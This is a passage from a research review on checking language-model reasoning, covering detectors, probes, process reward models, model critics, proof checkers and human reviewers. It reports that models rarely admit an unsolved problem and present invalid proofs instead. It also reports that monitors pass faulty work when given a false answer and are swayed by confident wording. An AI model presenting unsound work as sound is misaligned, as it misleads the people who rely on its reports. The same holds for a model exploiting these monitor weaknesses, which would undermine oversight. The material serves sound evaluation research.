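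Detectors that use surface features do not get steadily worse as models become more capable. The classroom detector did worst on Claude 4.5 Sonnet but well on GPT-5, which was not one of the weaker models in that group. Xiong and colleagues found that further training could make the same model's errors either easier or harder to detect. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested the same eleven text features on two Qwen3 models, with four billion and eight billion parameters. The features included sentence length, the position of the final answer, and the frequency of cue words suggesting that the model was checking or retracing its work. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

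Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, and they differ much less than successive generations of frontier models do. The evidence so far better supports the claim that detectability varies with the writer than the claim that it falls as models improve.

F1 is a poor way to settle the question because it falls as mistakes become rarer. A detector trained on an older model may also fail on a newer one because the cues have changed, and retraining could then restore its performance. A fair test would be to give several generations of models the same questions, train a separate detector for each on the same features, and compare the detectors' AUROC. Only a decline in AUROC across generations would suggest that D had fallen.

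### Whether richer signals remove the limit

Giving a detector access to hidden states or token probabilities can raise the part of the ceiling that crude surface features impose, but may not remove the rest. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, trained classifiers to recognise what a passage of reasoning was doing, such as recalling a formula or performing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, hidden states gave an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the better of two word-count methods, so the word counts had missed useful information. However, the researchers took these passages from responses with right answers, and recognising what a reasoning step does is a different task from recognising that it is faulty.

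Hidden states are also limited in what they can add. A model computes them from the question and the text so far, so a detector that uses them cannot in principle do better than one that makes perfect use of that text, as Subhnil and colleagues note. They may still be very useful in practice, because the trained model has already done some of the processing needed to interpret the text.

Subhnil and colleagues tested how much of this advantage a detector could obtain. They collected 144,000 responses to hard mathematics problems from each Qwen3 model and trained probes, which are classifiers that take hidden states as input. Their main probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, a little under 0.04 higher than the eleven text features. They had decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.05 would not be sufficient evidence that a probe was using information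 in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC only to about the level of the probe alone.

They also wanted to find the step at which a response failed. To label it, they restarted the model from many points in each wrong response and recorded how often the new continuations reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the one after which the success rate never rose above 10% again. A failing step in this sense is not the same as a wrong step, because a model can make a false statement and recover from it, and a continuation can reach the right answer through an invalid argument.

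Failing steps typically came about 70% of the way through the smaller model's responses, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always chose a point a fixed proportion of the way through. On 2,289 responses, the probes trained for this task came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the rule. None of the ten training runs beat the rule. For the larger model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, which reached 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

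This result doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged five probes, the combination beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one of two training settings. Also, for about half of the responses, the hidden states meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one.

The researchers think noisy labels were the bigger obstacle, which is plausible because they ran only 4 to 16 restarts at each point. If a model would still succeed from some point 20% of the time, eight independent restarts would all fail about 17% of the time, making the response look beyond recovery. Labels based on up to 16 restarts agreed with those from a more thorough search about 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the highest score a detector could reach against such labels.

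Uncertainty profiles gave more favourable results for predicting wrong answers. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured a model's uncertainty at each token as it wrote. They used three measures, including entropy, and applied each to both the next token and the eventual answer. They then summarised each of the six resulting series with five numbers:

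- the average near the beginning, in the middle and near the end
- the slope of a straight line through the values
- how closely the values followed that line

A logistic regression used these 30 features to predict whether the answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five small models. The highest score was slightly below the 0.82 that Xiong and colleagues obtained from surface features on MathQA, although the models and problems differ. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, the scores ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, and those for two models were close to chance.

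Grünefeld and colleagues also found that the pattern that marks an error depends on the kind of model. Uncertainty tended to follow a straighter line for right answers in Llama 3.1, but for wrong answers in models trained to produce long reasoning. A detector that learned the first pattern could misjudge answers from the second kind of model, so detectors that use signals from inside the model can still fail when the model changes.

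Other internal signals also transfer unevenly. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on labelled mathematics solutions and tested them on seven reasoning models. On GSM8K, the AUROC for predicting wrong answers ranged from 0.31 to 0.76. Including information about how each probe's output changed during a response added about 0.20 to the AUROC when the researchers trained and tested on GSM8K. But a classifier of these changes lost 0.19 when trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on GSM8K.

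These signals appear so early that it is unclear what they measure. In experiments by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, detectors for mathematical errors were nearly as accurate with the first 5% of the reasoning as with all of it. Most errors presumably come later, so the detectors were probably recognising difficult questions or a model that was struggling from the start. Grünefeld and colleagues likewise report an AUROC of 0.801 after 300 tokens, though that may be much of the solution to a grade-school problem. Predicting an error before the model makes it isn't the same as finding a fault in an argument, though it could help decide when to stop and try again.

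Some uncertainty measures also respond directly to length. *U-Space* inserted increasingly long counting sequences before an answer and checked that the model still gave the same answer, so any systematic change in the score had to come from the extra text. Some ways of combining token-level uncertainty raised the score, and others lowered it. A detector based on such a measure can therefore reintroduce the length cue that its developer meant to avoid.

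Richer signals do help with some tasks, but better features can't correct the labels used to test them.

### Telling a ceiling from a weak classifier

Apart from sampling error, a detector's score on new data is a lower bound on the ceiling. A disappointing score alone is not evidence of a true limit, because another detector might score higher. Several further tests can help determine whether the limit is real.

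Learning curves show how a classifier's accuracy changes as the training set grows. If accuracy on new texts is still rising, the developer needs more data. If accuracy is much higher on the training texts than on new ones, the classifier is probably memorising, and more data or a simpler model may help. If both accuracies have levelled off at a similar score, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to make much difference.

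The added data must be varied. Ahtisham and colleagues' 30,300 labels all came from 63 lessons, so a useful learning curve for their detector would require adding whole lessons. Adding more labels from the same lessons could produce a flat curve even if new lessons would help a lot.

Training a more flexible classifier on the same features shows whether the original one missed useful combinations. Subhnil and colleagues used logistic regression on eleven text features and obtained an AUROC of 0.755 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.738 for the larger one. Boosted decision trees, which can represent interactions between features, raised these scores to 0.778 and 0.773. Logistic regression therefore understated how well the text features could perform, and using it as the only baseline would have overstated the advantage of hidden states.

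Grünefeld and colleagues found the opposite with their uncertainty profiles, where boosted trees scored lower than logistic regression in nine of ten comparisons. This suggests that logistic regression had already captured most of the signal, but the trees may have had too little data to learn more complicated patterns. A learning curve for each classifier would help separate these explanations. All five classifiers scored similarly on the classroom data, which is consistent with a limit in the word weights but could also reflect the small number of lessons.

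**Matched pairs** can give an upper limit on accuracy, which neither of the other tests can. A researcher pairs faulty texts with sound texts that have the same feature values. A detector that uses only those features must give both texts in a pair the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right. If a share m of the faulty texts in a balanced test set have such partners, with no sound text used twice, no such detector can exceed an accuracy of 1 − m/2 on that set. If 40% of the faulty texts have partners, the limit is 80%.

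Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so researchers usually have to use approximate ones. Jeong and colleagues compared passages that used similar words for different purposes with passages that used different words for the same purpose. For all eight types of reasoning step, the typical result favoured purpose over wording, although the evidence was clear for only five. The same design would work for errors if researchers paired a sound step with a similarly worded wrong one. With approximate matches, 1 − m/2 is only an estimate, because a detector might use the small remaining differences.

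Researchers can also create pairs by changing a number or removing a "not" from a sound solution. These pairs can show that a detector misses a particular fault, but not how common that fault is. A detector that misses every altered digit may still do well if most real errors come with other warning signs, so researchers have to estimate the share m from errors that models make on their own.

Independent relabelling checks whether the detector or the annotators made the remaining mistakes. Experts can review a random sample of outputs without seeing the original label or the detector's prediction. If they side with the detector in many of the disagreements, the score understates its performance and a new classifier won't fix the problem. Reviewing only the disagreements would take less work but would bias the result, because it would miss cases where the detector and the original annotator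 made the same mistake.

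## Checking the reasoning step by step

Unlike a detector based on surface features, a step-level check tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In the coat problem, it would mark "10% of 80 is 8" as wrong because the previous sentence had already reduced the price to 60. This takes far more work than counting words. The best checkers now catch most wrong steps in difficult mathematics, but they do much worse when the final answer is right, and in those cases a label for the final answer gives no sign of the error.

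### The procedure

A step-level check has four stages:

1. Split the reasoning text into steps. Evaluators often make this easy by asking the model to number them.
2. Judge each step, given the question and the steps before it.
3. Report the first step that fails.
4. Combine the verdicts. The usual rule is to pass a text only if every step passes.

Evaluators disagree about how to treat the steps after the first fault. In the coat solution, "so the coat costs £52" follows from a second discount of £8, but that discount is wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues counted any step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict competition judge would. A checker that only tests whether each step follows from the last would accept the £52 step, which their rule marks as wrong, even if it had caught the original mistake.

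Requiring every step to pass can turn a small false-alarm rate per step into a large one per solution. If a checker wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will reject 26% of sound ten-step solutions and 60% of sound thirty-step ones. But it can also reject a faulty solution by catching only one of several wrong steps, so scores for whole solutions are often higher than scores for individual steps.

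### Process reward models

Process reward models are language models trained to score the steps of a solution. In the basic version, the model reads the question and the solution so far and estimates how likely each step is to be correct. The evaluator chooses how to combine the scores, such as by taking the lowest, and what threshold the result must meet. If the threshold is 0.5, a solution whose steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 would get 0.40 and fail.

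Scoring takes little compute because the model doesn't write anything, though this also means it gives no explanation. Most of the effort goes into labeling the training data. Khalifa and colleagues trained a scorer of this kind to compare with their own method, using PRM800K, a dataset with 712,000 step labels for 98,000 solutions.

Developers can label steps without paying annotators by restarting a model after each step and recording how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that process reward models measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is correct. The objection clearly applies to labels made this way. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but the step would get an excellent score because it always leads to the right answer, 1/4.

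### Language models as critics

An evaluator can instead prompt a general-purpose language model to criticise each step. This needs no training labels, and the critic gives reasons a person can inspect. But it takes more computation, because the critic may write thousands of words about a short solution.

The verdicts also depend on the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues tested open-weight reasoning models on the two hardest parts of *ProcessBench* and found that changing a few words in the instructions could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. On *Hard2Verify*, the two best models at judging steps were only 2.7 points apart. The tests used different models and problems, but a gap that small could easily depend on which model the prompt happened to suit.

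Many of the critics' outputs contained no usable verdict. Some critics solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while the inaccurate ones included a large cluster at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Khalifa and colleagues reduced these problems with a short round of training. They had a reasoning model write critiques of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdict on every step matched the human label, using about 8,000 step labels in total. The resulting checker, ThinkPRM, outperformed process reward models trained on roughly 100 times as much data. Training the largest version took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

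The filter compared only the verdicts, so a critique could pass even if it called a step wrong for a bad reason. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious critiques may remain. A checker trained this way can therefore reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which is the fault it is supposed to detect.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker checks proofs written as code in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules of the logic. The kernel needs no labels, always gives the same result for the same proof, and is not affected by fluent writing.

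The difficulty is getting the proof into code. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared formal proofs with ordinary written ones on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition. The best specialised model it cites, Goedel-Prover-V2, formally proved less than 19% of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote proofs in ordinary language for a subset of the problems, and human judges accepted its proofs for almost 83% of them. Seed-Prover, an elaborate private system, had reached 50% with formal proofs, but Dekoninck and colleagues considered it too different for a direct comparison.

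These systems date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. The comparison is also uneven, because a kernel checked the formal proofs, while people, who miss errors, checked the informal ones. Even so, an evaluator who insisted on formal proofs would have had to discard a lot of good mathematics, because a failed formalisation doesn't mean the argument was wrong.

### How well models judge steps

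*Hard2Verify*, which Pandit and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing, is one of the more demanding tests of step-level checks. Annotators spent more than 500 hours labeling its 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review. They averaged about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution, so human step labeling takes far too long for routine use.

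The researchers tested 29 verifiers, including both critics and process reward models. Their main score is Balanced F1, which combines the accuracy on correct steps with the accuracy on wrong ones. They also give the ordinary average of the two accuracies, and together the two figures determine the accuracies themselves. The percentages below are calculated this way, on the assumption that each model did better on correct steps, which fits the pattern the researchers describe:

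| Critic | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 18.4 |

A coin flip would score 50. Llama scores much lower because it approves almost everything, and Pandit and colleagues found that weaker critics tend to pass nearly every step. Approval from such a critic therefore gives very little information about whether the reasoning is sound.

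Process reward models did poorly too. UniversalPRM-7B scored highest of the six at judging steps, with 60.3, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 35.5. The Qwen model had been among the best at finding the first error on *ProcessBench*, with a score of 78.3, but it scored only 37.3 at the same task on *Hard2Verify*. Most of the *Hard2Verify* problems ask for open-ended answers such as proofs, and stronger models wrote the solutions. A checker's published score may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will do on harder material.

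Critics did better when they reasoned for longer. The Balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is inherently sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than combining several quick checks.

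The way the evaluator asks for the first error also affects the score. When the critics judged every step and the researchers took the first one marked wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating errors rose from 52.5 to 62.8, and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on the model one plans to use.

In a case study of its disagreements with human annotators, Seed-OSS-36B kept accepting claims with too little justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS accepted both steps. The case study covered one critic and gave only two examples in detail, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. A lenient checker would probably miss them, though, because no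 statement in the solution is obviously false.

### How models compare with human judges

*The Open Proof Corpus* tests the final verdict on a proof instead of the verdicts on its steps. Thirteen judges, all of them former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues then had various models judge 292 of these proofs. The costs here are their totals divided by 292:

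| Judge | Agreement with human label | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | $0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | $0.46 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | $0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | $0.07 |
| Rejecting every proof | 64% | none |

The last row is the baseline, a judge that rejects every proof, which is right 64% of the time because only 36% of the proofs were correct. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than this baseline. Qwen3-235B was 7.5 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5 but cost about a thirtieth as much, so it could be good value for a first pass.

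Dekoninck and colleagues measure human performance by how often two judges agreed on the same proof, which was 90.4% of the time. They describe the best models as on a par with people, which seems fair. If the two judges make independent mistakes at the same rate, 90.4% agreement means each is wrong about 5% of the time. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent of the judges' mistakes, its single verdicts would be wrong about 6% of the time. But the human figure comes from a different set of proofs, and 292 proofs are too few to distinguish 5% from 6%.

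Several models were worse at judging their own proofs than those by other models. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 84.8% to 87.8% of those by the three other models in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also scored lowest on their own proofs, although Qwen3-235B scored highest on its own. A model that overlooked a gap while writing a proof may well overlook it again while checking, so using a different model as the checker is safer.

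Checking would be easier if models' outputs stated when a problem was unsolved, but they rarely did. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 that included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. All but five of these came from o3, and even o3 produced a bad proof more often than an admission of failure. An evaluator who relied on such admissions would miss at least 93% of the incorrect solutions.

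### When the final answer is right

On competition problems with final answers, requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8%, but o3's by almost 30%. Step-level checks are most useful when a right answer comes with an invalid proof, but a right answer also seems to make critics more lenient.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset called VAIR to measure this. The name stands for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took school and competition problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer:

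- **Missing premises:** they removed a fact from the question, so the solution appears to invent it.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** they put the steps in random order.
- **Missing reasoning:** they deleted an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** they had Gemini 3 Flash write a pompous solution that asserts the answer without deriving it.

Nine models graded the 1,001 damaged solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the fault. The best, Claude Fable 5, detected the fault in 83.4% of the solutions, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5 and only 25.2% for the older o1. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems and detected at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. The researchers report that process reward models fail in similar ways.

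A group of 195 adults from the United States did better than most of the models. On an easier subset of the problems, they noticed 74.5% of the damaged solutions, though they solved only 80.8% of the problems themselves. But they struggled with deleted steps, as did all the models.

Some of these faults are arguably a matter of convention. A competent reader can fill in a missing line of school arithmetic and might reasonably give full marks. The models had grading instructions to penalise "logical leaps", with a worked example of shuffled steps. Another example left out a step, but the only reason given for its grade was that the student had invented facts not in the question, so no example showed a solution losing marks for the gap itself. Some of the low scores on missing reasoning may therefore reflect a lenient standard more than an inability to see the gap.

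Even circular reasoning can be hard to classify. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a nonsensical "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote. But the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60, which a generous grader could accept as a check of the answer.

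Sun and colleagues also tried to show that the right answer causes the leniency. Solutions with wrong answers might have been easier to catch because Gemini had written them in a recognisable style, so the researchers generated 240 more that imitated the original solutions' style. Five models still caught 89% to nearly 100% of these. Style is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although the kinds of fault still differed between the two sets.

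One experiment used damaged solutions that four open-weight models had wrongly approved. It left the original faults in place and added 1 to each final answer, which changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts to "invalid". Replacing only the model's internal representation of the answer had a similar effect. Verdicts therefore depend heavily on the answer. The models may still have missed the original fault, because changing the answer creates a new fault that is much easier to find.

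### Giving the checker the answer

The VAIR graders had to work out the answer themselves. Many benchmarks come with a reference answer, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* shows why giving it to the checker can produce misleading scores.

Its researchers collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models labelled the first false step in each, and the lead researcher settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. Eight other models, or monitors, then looked for errors, both with and without the reference answer. (Gemini 3.1 Pro served in both roles.)

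Knowing the answer seemed to help a great deal. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of sound solutions passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But almost all of the gain in recall came from solutions with wrong answers, where a monitor can infer that there is an error somewhere without reading a line of the argument:

| | Change in recall with the answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83 solutions) | +0.299 |
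| Right answer with an error (24 solutions) | −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030) |

The second interval includes zero, so the study doesn't show that the reference answer made monitors worse on those solutions. It also found no sign of improvement, even though the prompt warned that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it (guessing would score 0.5).

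A rule that flags every solution whose answer differs from the reference would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset, higher than the average monitor's. But it would miss all 24 errors in solutions with correct answers. A checker can therefore get a high aggregate score without examining the reasoning.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had earlier found the exact first error without help. When told the wrong answer was correct, the monitors passed the solution in 98 of those cases, more than half.

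The opposite manipulation led monitors to report errors that didn't exist. When the researchers paired sound solutions with wrong reference answers, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error at a step in the middle of the argument instead of just noting that the answers differed. A checker that treats an answer as wrong can therefore make up a flaw in the reasoning to explain it.

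False answers misled even the better monitors. Claude Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy without the answer, 0.844, but its flag rate on the faulty solutions fell from 83% to 19% when it was given a matching false answer. Reference answers are sometimes wrong in practice, as this study's review of the questions showed, so the problem can arise even when nobody supplies a false answer on purpose.

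By contrast, *The Open Proof Corpus* found that giving judges a full reference solution changed their accuracy by only −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This may be because many proof problems have no short answer to match, so a judge still has to compare arguments.

Finding the exact faulty step was difficult even for the people and models that made the labels. The human labels and an independent set produced by a debate between models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The monitors found the exact step in 26% of faulty solutions when they didn't have the answer and 38% when they did. Some of their misses were probably defensible choices of a neighbouring step.

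The 24 errors in reasoning that reached the right answer were also mostly minor. Eight occurred in an exploratory passage or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. The labels excluded proofs that were merely incomplete, so the study doesn't measure how well monitors notice missing steps.

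### Claims that the text can't settle

Most of these tests use mathematics, where a careful reader can usually check a step using the question and some background knowledge. In research reports, however, a conclusion may follow logically from a source that is wrong or out of date.

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li et al., 2026) examines evaluations of "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Many existing evaluations use a language model to grade the report or to check whether each cited page supports its claim. A report can pass both tests and still be false. For example, a report may accurately cite a 2023 article for TikTok's legal status in the United States, but the claim may be out of date.

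To test this, the researchers chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly. They generated one report with information from December 2025 and two that simulated older knowledge. On an existing benchmark, the current reports scored 50.02 for comprehensiveness, and those with knowledge up to January 2025 scored 50.04.

DREAM gives the evaluator the same search tools as the system that wrote the report. It extracts factual claims, turns each one into a neutral search query, and compares the claim with the evidence it finds, regardless of what the report cited. To evaluate the reasoning, an agent writes questions specific to the topic and a plan for checking the report's answers against independent sources. When the researchers injected factual errors into reports, DREAM's scores fell as the number of errors grew, while scores from existing benchmarks barely changed.

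This suggests that an evaluator needs outside evidence to handle unverifiable claims, though injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A search can also return the same bad source that the report relied on. Reasoning remained harder to check than coverage of key facts. Human raters scored the verifiability of DREAM's reasoning questions at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 for its coverage questions.

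### Missing cases and the wrong theorem

Suppose a model is given the task of finding every number x that satisfies x² = 4x, and it replies: "If x is 4, both sides equal 16. So x = 4 is a solution." Both sentences are true, and the second follows from the first. A checker that accepts a text whenever every step is correct would accept this reply, even though it omits the other solution, x = 0.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) calls this the "completeness blind spot". Substituting a proposed answer into an equation can prove that the answer is correct, but not that it is the only one. Testing more candidates doesn't solve the problem unless the checker can show that it has tried every possible answer. The paper is mainly conceptual and its case studies are modest, but this point doesn't depend on them because it follows from logic.

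The same thing happens in longer proofs that divide a problem into cases. Each case may be correct while the list of cases is incomplete. *Hard2Verify* partly deals with this, because its annotators marked the step that introduced an incomplete list as wrong. A more general remedy is to add a final check of whether the steps together establish what the question asked. This is harder than checking a line of algebra, and even human reviewers have difficulty spotting missing steps.

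A formal proof checker can guarantee completeness if the formal statement requires it. To prove in Lean that every solution of x² = 4x is either 0 or 4, one has to rule out all other numbers, and Lean's kernel will reject a proof that doesn't. But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the statement it was given. If a language model translated the question as "show that 4 satisfies x² = 4x", the kernel would correctly accept a proof of that much easier claim, even though the proof wouldn't answer the original question.

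Safe checks each step of a model's reasoning in Lean. Yin points out that Lean's kernel is reliable, but a language model writes the statements it checks. In one of Yin's own case studies, a verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. Bad translations can also cause false alarms, as they did in the formal checks of human-written derivations. Someone can investigate a false alarm, but there is no warning when a mistranslated statement passes.

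Yin argues that complete checking is possible only for properties that someone can specify formally. In medicine or current affairs, an evaluator can verify each claim in a report but cannot prove that the report left out nothing important. DREAM's checklist of key facts helps evaluators find omissions, but the checklist may have gaps too.

For mathematics, the remaining task is to compare the formal statement with the original question. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, since the statement may be a few lines long and the proof hundreds, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language. A second language model could make the comparison for less money than an expert, but Yin warns that one model isn't an independent check on another, because both may misread the question in the same way.

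## What human reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers have some advantages over automatic checks. They know things that the text doesn't mention, they can ask the writer for a missing step, and they can be held responsible for their verdicts. But a reviewer can only ask for a missing step after noticing the gap, and one who doesn't know the subject has no outside knowledge to apply.

Several recent studies tested how well people find faults in reasoning, usually by planting faults in reasoning that was otherwise sound. Most participants were students or crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). They found many of the arithmetic errors and contradictions but missed most of the omissions.

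### Contradictions, fabrications and omissions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested 800 American crowdworkers on moral judgements by a language model. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture, a short description and a benchmark label for whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step justifications for its verdicts, and two people checked that these were sound. The researchers left some justifications intact and planted one fault in each of the others:

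- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the rest of the text.
- **Fabrication:** they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Omissions count as missing steps, and contradictions count as wrong steps. The fabrications also count as wrong steps rather than unverifiable claims, because participants could check them against the picture.

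Each participant saw one justification with its verdict and answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Half of the verdicts disagreed with the benchmark label. These are the shares of participants who reported an error:

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
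| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

The first row gives false-alarm rates and the others give recall. Converting these rates to AUROC, as with the earlier single-threshold results, gives 0.77 for contradictions, 0.75 for fabrications and 0.62 for omissions. A word-count detector also scored about 0.62 at predicting wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, although that is a different task.

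People who missed a fault trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Their average trust was 3.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 for sound reasoning and 1.99 among those who reported the fault. In 27.5% of omission cases, the participant both missed the fault and gave a high rating for agreement or trust. This happened about half as often with contradictions and fabrications.

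Omissions are hard to find because nothing on the page marks them. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, and a fabrication by looking for the thing mentioned in the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needs and check whether the text includes it. A reader who can do the calculation in the coat problem may fill in the skipped discount without noticing that it is missing.

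Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants who passed these texts may have noticed the gap but thought the missing premise too obvious to state. The 39.4% figure is therefore probably lower than the share of people who could have identified the gap if asked directly.

### The verdict and the tone

Participants reported errors much more often when the verdict contradicted the label. Averaged over the three faults, recall rose from 46% to 69%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 27%, so the difference between them stayed at about 42 percentage points. Disliking a verdict seems to have made people more willing to report an error, but not much better at telling faulty reasoning from sound reasoning.

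Some of the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable, though. A justification for a verdict that most people reject has to give weight to the wrong considerations, even if each sentence is accurate. The labels also record a consensus on moral questions, so "wrong" is less definite here than in arithmetic.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone at random, adding words such as "might" or "perhaps" to some texts and "definitely" or "obvious" to others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The tone was unrelated to whether a text contained errors, so participants were misled by the kind of cue that a surface-feature detector counts.

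Park and colleagues attribute this to confident wording suppressing error detection. But the averages fit the rest of their data only if they include the texts with sound reasoning, so part of the decrease may reflect fewer false alarms. They do report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which participants already found hardest to detect.

### Models miss omissions too

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the fabrications and 30% to 68% of the omissions.

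The researchers then repeated the check five times on 50 texts of each kind. The verifier identified the contradictions in every call and the fabrications in 95.6% of calls, but the omissions in only 28.4%. Repeating the same check is a poor remedy, because all five attempts together caught only 42.0% of the omissions.

Changing the instructions helped much more:

| Instructions to the model | Omissions found | False-alarm rate |
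|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of the possible fault types | 79% | 20% |
| Request to look for omissions | 90% | 50% |

Listing the fault types more than doubled recall at no cost in false alarms. Asking specifically for omissions found a few more, but the model then objected to half of the sound texts. (The paper is inconsistent about which instructions it used for its main results. The 28.4% in the repeated test is close to the result for the generic question.)

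The models could evidently find many of these gaps once they were prompted to look for them. The same may be true of people, who were asked only about "a factual or logical error". An omission is arguably neither, so a participant could notice one and still answer no. Park and colleagues did not test other instructions on people.

Omissions may also be the most common fault in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify faults in 200 unedited justifications from each of the six models, omissions outnumbered contradictions and fabrications. Two people reviewed a sample of these classifications and agreed 92% of the time. Still, the count relies on a model to find omissions, the fault that models find least reliably. Moral justifications may also leave more unsaid than mathematical proofs do.

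### Emotional wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, a few words expressing certainty changed how often people reported errors. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested how emotional language affects people's ability to recognise fallacies in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites and had language models write four emotional versions of each. In one circular argument, being overweight shortens your life because it is unhealthy. One emotional version adds "sadly", "heartbreakingly" and "tragically" but no further reason.

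Three crowdworkers read each argument and chose one of five fallacies or "none". All were native English speakers with some higher education. The researchers combined their answers by majority vote and calculated macro F1 for naming the right fallacy:

| Version | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 |
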